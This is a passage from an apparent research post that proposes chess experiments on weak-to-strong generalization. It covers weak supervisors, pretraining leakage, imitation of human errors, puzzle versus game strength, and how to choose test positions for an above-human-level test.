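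Supervisors with matched accuracy may also solve different puzzles. The shallow engine might solve short mates while Maia solves puzzles with natural-looking captures, and their students would then receive correct labels on different puzzles. The researchers could control for this by keeping only puzzles that both supervisors solve or both miss. If each solved 40% of puzzles independently, both would be right on 16% and both wrong on 36%, so 52% would remain, and a training set of 50,000 would require about 96,000 puzzles. The two supervisors' labels would then differ only on puzzles that both missed. Replacing those wrong labels with random moves would give a third set for comparison.

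Using Stockfish as both supervisor and judge could give the shallow supervisor an advantage, because it shares its evaluation of positions with the deeper version that judges the answers. Puzzles with a single clearly best move should keep this advantage small. Checking the test answers with Leela would help confirm that.

The experiment could take little compute. Frisoni and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter model trained on Lichess games without a rating cap, and it scored 54% against Stockfish at level 0 before further training. Such a model can already write legal moves, so its score before training on puzzles would be meaningful, unlike the 0.0% in the 2026 experiments. They finetuned models of this size for 5,000 updates in about 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, five runs of 7,800 updates for each of the 12 supervisors and five for the ceiling would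 take about two days. The results might not carry over to much larger language models, but they would show whether the type of error matters enough to justify a larger experiment.

If random errors led to clearly better results, that would suggest that transfer is poor because the student copies its supervisor's mistakes, as in the control runs proposed for OpenAI's experiment. A gap between the shallow engine and Maia would be especially useful to find. People who supervise AI systems will make human mistakes, so an experiment with the wrong kind of weak supervisor could give a misleading estimate of how well their supervision would work.

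## What a test above human level would need

Engine-checked answers make it possible to score a student above human level, but the published experiments haven't done so. In the OpenAI experiment and the 2026 one with open models, the supervisors were small language models. The networks trained on capped Lichess games had human supervisors but reached a rating of only about 1500, which many club players exceed.

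PGR doesn't measure how the student compares with people, because the formula doesn't include people's scores. If a supervisor solves 7% of the puzzles, the student 37% and the ceiling model 40%, PGR is 0.91, even if a decent amateur would solve 60%.

A test above human level needs a supervisor about as good as strong players, positions that those players usually get wrong, and a student that could get them right. With a much weaker supervisor, a student can improve a lot and still play worse than people. If the positions are easy, strong players already solve almost all of them, so a student can barely do better. If the student lacks the ability to solve the positions, its failure is not evidence about weak supervision.

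### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, one of which they call pretraining leakage. Their models were pretrained on games by players rated 1800 or higher, which contain much better moves than a tiny supervisor's labels. A future model may have skills that nobody has demonstrated in text, for instance because it learned them through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such skills to be harder to bring out.

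Leakage should have inflated the chess results. Transfer from the weakest supervisors was poor anyway, and it might have been worse without the leaked games.

The same games would matter less with a human supervisor, because games by 1800-rated players contain few moves that a 2500-rated supervisor would miss. But the paper mentions no upper limit on the ratings, so the data may have included some engine games, which contain many such moves.

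Human games alone probably don't produce a student strong enough for the test. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network on 1.07 billion Lichess games with the same cutoff of 1800 and no engine answers. It reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale, and 1890 after further training on games by players rated 2200 or higher. A larger network might do better, but this one is far weaker than the best human players.

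Burns and colleagues have some evidence that weak supervision can work without leakage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students did significantly better than AlexNet. A chess version would need a student that became strong without seeing the answers.

### Ease of imitation

The other problem is that future models may imitate people more easily than today's models imitate smaller models. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can probably predict people's answers well, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own answers, predicting what a person would say may be the easiest way to fit the labels. OpenAI's student models had no comparable training in predicting small models, and the larger students copied their supervisors less.

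Language models can already predict human chess moves quite well. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 53.7% accuracy on moves from Lichess blitz games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, which was built for this task. A language model that has read millions of human games might therefore learn from a strong player's labels to imitate that player, including the player's blunders.

Researchers could test this with two copies of a network that learned chess by playing against itself. One copy would also learn, through a separate output, to predict human moves at different ratings. Both would then train on the same labels from strong players. If the copy trained to predict human moves repeats more of the players' mistakes, ease of imitation is a real problem. If the test used only positions that strong players get wrong, the human games would reveal few correct answers.

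This seems feasible. Badanin describes UniMaia, a 2026 system that adds a text encoder, trained on Lichess games, to an unchanged Leela-based network so that users can control the system's opening and playing strength.

### Strong chess networks without search

The student should choose its move without searching, because a search could find good moves regardless of what the weak labels had taught it. The best-known candidate is a 270-million-parameter transformer from Ruoss and colleagues. It was trained to predict Stockfish's estimates of winning chances, using a dataset called ChessBench. The dataset has 15.3 billion estimates, one for each legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and chooses the best.

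The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, but only 2299 against bots. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that the two pools may have different scales, that people resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots punish its occasional tactical mistakes more harshly. For this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, where people play much better than in blitz.

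The transformer scored 95.4% on Ruoss and colleagues' test of 10,000 puzzles, which were rated from 399 to 2867. They show the results by puzzle rating only as a chart, in which Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, followed by Leela and AlphaZero (both with search) and then the transformer.

Miłosz and colleagues report that a newer Leela network, also without search, solved 93.9% of 100,000 randomly chosen puzzles but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. It found 99.9% of mates in one, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Hard puzzles can therefore still measure large improvements in networks of this kind.

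### Language models in 2026

Bhaskar and colleagues tested several language models in October 2026. Each model played 32 games against engines of different strengths, with ratings tied to the Lichess scale. They also gave the models 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions and measured how often the first move avoided a mistake, meaning a loss of at least 10 percentage points in expected win rate.

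| Model | Estimated rating | No mistake, puzzles | No mistake, ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 73.6% |
| C1-4B | lost all 32 games | 43.2% | 38.8% |

QUEEN is their own model, which joins a Leela network to a small language model so it can explain its moves. On the same scale, they put the median grandmaster at 2730. Badanin gives a rating error of about ±70 points for 100 games, which suggests about ±120 for 32. QUEEN could therefore be somewhat weaker or stronger than a typical grandmaster at blitz. The general-purpose models in the table are well below that level, though newer ones may play better.

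Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe C1, a 4-billion-parameter model, in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. They gave Gemini-3-Flash Stockfish's best lines, had it write explanations as if it were discovering the moves itself, and trained C1 on those explanations. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded C1 for finding Stockfish's move. C1 found the first move in 48.1% of their test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini-3-Flash. This isn't weak-to-strong generalization, even though C1 scored higher than Gemini-3-Flash, because the explanations started from the correct answers.

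The same test shows how quickly accuracy can fall as puzzles get harder. GPT-5 solved 95% of the beginner puzzles but 31% of the expert ones. Gemini-3-Pro did best on the expert puzzles, with 44%.

Comparing ratings from different papers is risky. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. They consider that these ratings should not be compared with one another or with Lichess ratings.

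### Good puzzle solvers can be poor players

C1 also shows that puzzle results can be misleading. It was about 10 percentage points behind GPT-5.6-Luna on puzzles, but 35 points behind on ordinary positions. It was also the only model in the table that did worse on ordinary positions than on puzzles.

Miłosz and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games. They finetuned the Leela network on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% overall and from 60.0% to 68.0% on the hardest set. But its playing strength fell by 258 rating points. In 1,000 games against the original network, the finetuned one won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

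Language models can show a milder version of this. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts chosen because they improved puzzle solving brought no statistically significant improvement in move quality in games against Stockfish.

Puzzle accuracy and playing strength often rise together, as Ruoss and colleagues found when they made their networks and training sets larger. The two seem to diverge mainly when training or prompting targets puzzles, and the students in weak-to-strong chess experiments train on puzzles. A student that solved more puzzles than grandmasters might still lose games to them. Researchers would have to either limit the claim of above-human performance to finding the best move in selected positions, or train the student on ordinary positions as well and have it play full games.

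### A student that hasn't seen the answers

The strongest models above are awkward choices for the student because they have already learned from superhuman answers. Stockfish labelled every position for the ChessBench transformer. QUEEN contains a Leela network, and its developers used Stockfish to filter its training data. If either model beat people after training on human labels, the most likely reason would be what it had already learned from the engines.

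Self-play is a better source of strength. AlphaZero and Leela learned by playing against themselves, without human games or Stockfish's evaluations. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's evaluation network was rated 2418 when it chose moves by evaluating the position after each possible move, without searching further. The 270-million-parameter transformer, which reached 2895 against people, was rated 2299 in the same tournament, so a self-play student could be strong enough.

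But Leela's move-choosing network was also trained on very strong answers, because it learned to reproduce the preferences of Leela's own search, which is superhuman. It already plays well before any weak supervision, so if such a network beat people after training on human labels, the labels might have contributed nothing.

One solution would be to train a network by self-play only to predict who will win, then add a new, untrained output for choosing moves and train it on the weak labels. Before training on those labels, the student could evaluate positions well but would have no way to choose a move directly. This resembles the image experiment, in which the students had learned a lot about images but had never been trained to predict the classes.

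The test should compare the self-play student with a network of the same design that starts from random weights and trains on the same human labels. That network could learn only from the labels, so any advantage the student had over it would have to come from self-play. A ceiling model would start from the self-play network and train on Stockfish's answers.

The ceiling could be too low if the model that sets it is trained on single moves. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter networks solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on the winning chances of every legal move and 65.7% when trained only on the best moves. Much of the difference came from the larger number of training examples, but single moves also leave out how good the alternatives are. Training a second ceiling model on the winning chances would show how much ability the first one lacks.

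Leela may also have hidden knowledge that would suit this kind of test. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sandmann and colleagues, which found that on puzzles with one winning move, the middle layers of a smaller, related network often found the move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. In the larger network, Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move was the second choice in 71% of the failures. Training on human labels might lead the larger network to choose some of these moves. But self-play finetuning without labelled puzzles had already raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%, so a student trained on human labels should be compared with one finetuned this way.

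### Choosing the test positions

Filtering by puzzle rating is a convenient first step because it removes positions that people find easy. But even puzzles rated 2400 are too easy for the best solvers. By the Elo formula, a solver rated 2800 should solve about 91% of puzzles rated 2400 and half of those rated 2800, which is close to the maximum rating in the set used by Ruoss and colleagues.

Researchers could also take positions from games between strong players, keeping those in which the player's move was a mistake by the 10-point definition. They should leave out moves made in time trouble.

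Selecting positions by one person's mistakes, however, makes that person look weaker than they are. Suppose two equally strong players each find the best move 60% of the time, and whether they succeed on a given position is pure chance. If researchers keep only the positions that the first player got wrong, that player scores 0% on the test, while the second still scores 60%. A student no better than either player would seem to beat the first by 60 points. The human score therefore has to come from a different group of players attempting the same positions.

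Positions in which most strong players choose the same wrong move would be especially useful. A student that had only learned the players' most common choice would get these positions wrong, so a student that finds the best move must have got it some other way. Maia-3 could suggest candidates by predicting strong players' moves, but people would have to confirm them.

The test should include only positions where Stockfish gives the same answer in two very deep searches and Leela agrees. This removes positions where the supposed best move still changes as the search deepens or depends on one engine's evaluation. It also removes some of the hardest positions, which may be the ones where a superhuman student would have the greatest advantage. Researchers shouldn't require a shallow search to agree, because a move that Stockfish finds only after a long search may be the kind that people miss.

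Each position should have **a clear margin** between the best and second-best moves, for example 10 percentage points in winning chances. This removes positions where exact-match scoring would reject a good alternative. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its network matched Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of puzzles and 56.3% of ordinary positions. In shuffled starting positions, where many moves are reasonable, it did so only 22.7% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

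The margin filter also removes most quiet positions, in which a strong player builds up an advantage through several small improvements, so the remaining test would mostly measure tactics. Another option is to keep more positions and accept more than one good move. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) does this by giving credit for moves that Stockfish rates as "alternatively good". For quiet positions, it would be better to measure how much each move reduces the player's chances of winning.

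**New positions.** The test should use positions from games played after the student's training data ends, because the student may have memorized public puzzles and their solutions. In ChessBench, 14.7% of the ordinary test positions and 1.3% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training set. Most of the repeated ordinary positions came from early in the game.

About 2,000 positions would be enough to detect a large difference. If a student solved 60% of them, the sampling error would be about 2 percentage points either way. Measuring the human score would take more work. At two minutes per position, one attempt at each would take about 67 hours, or a little over three hours each if 20 strong players split the positions.
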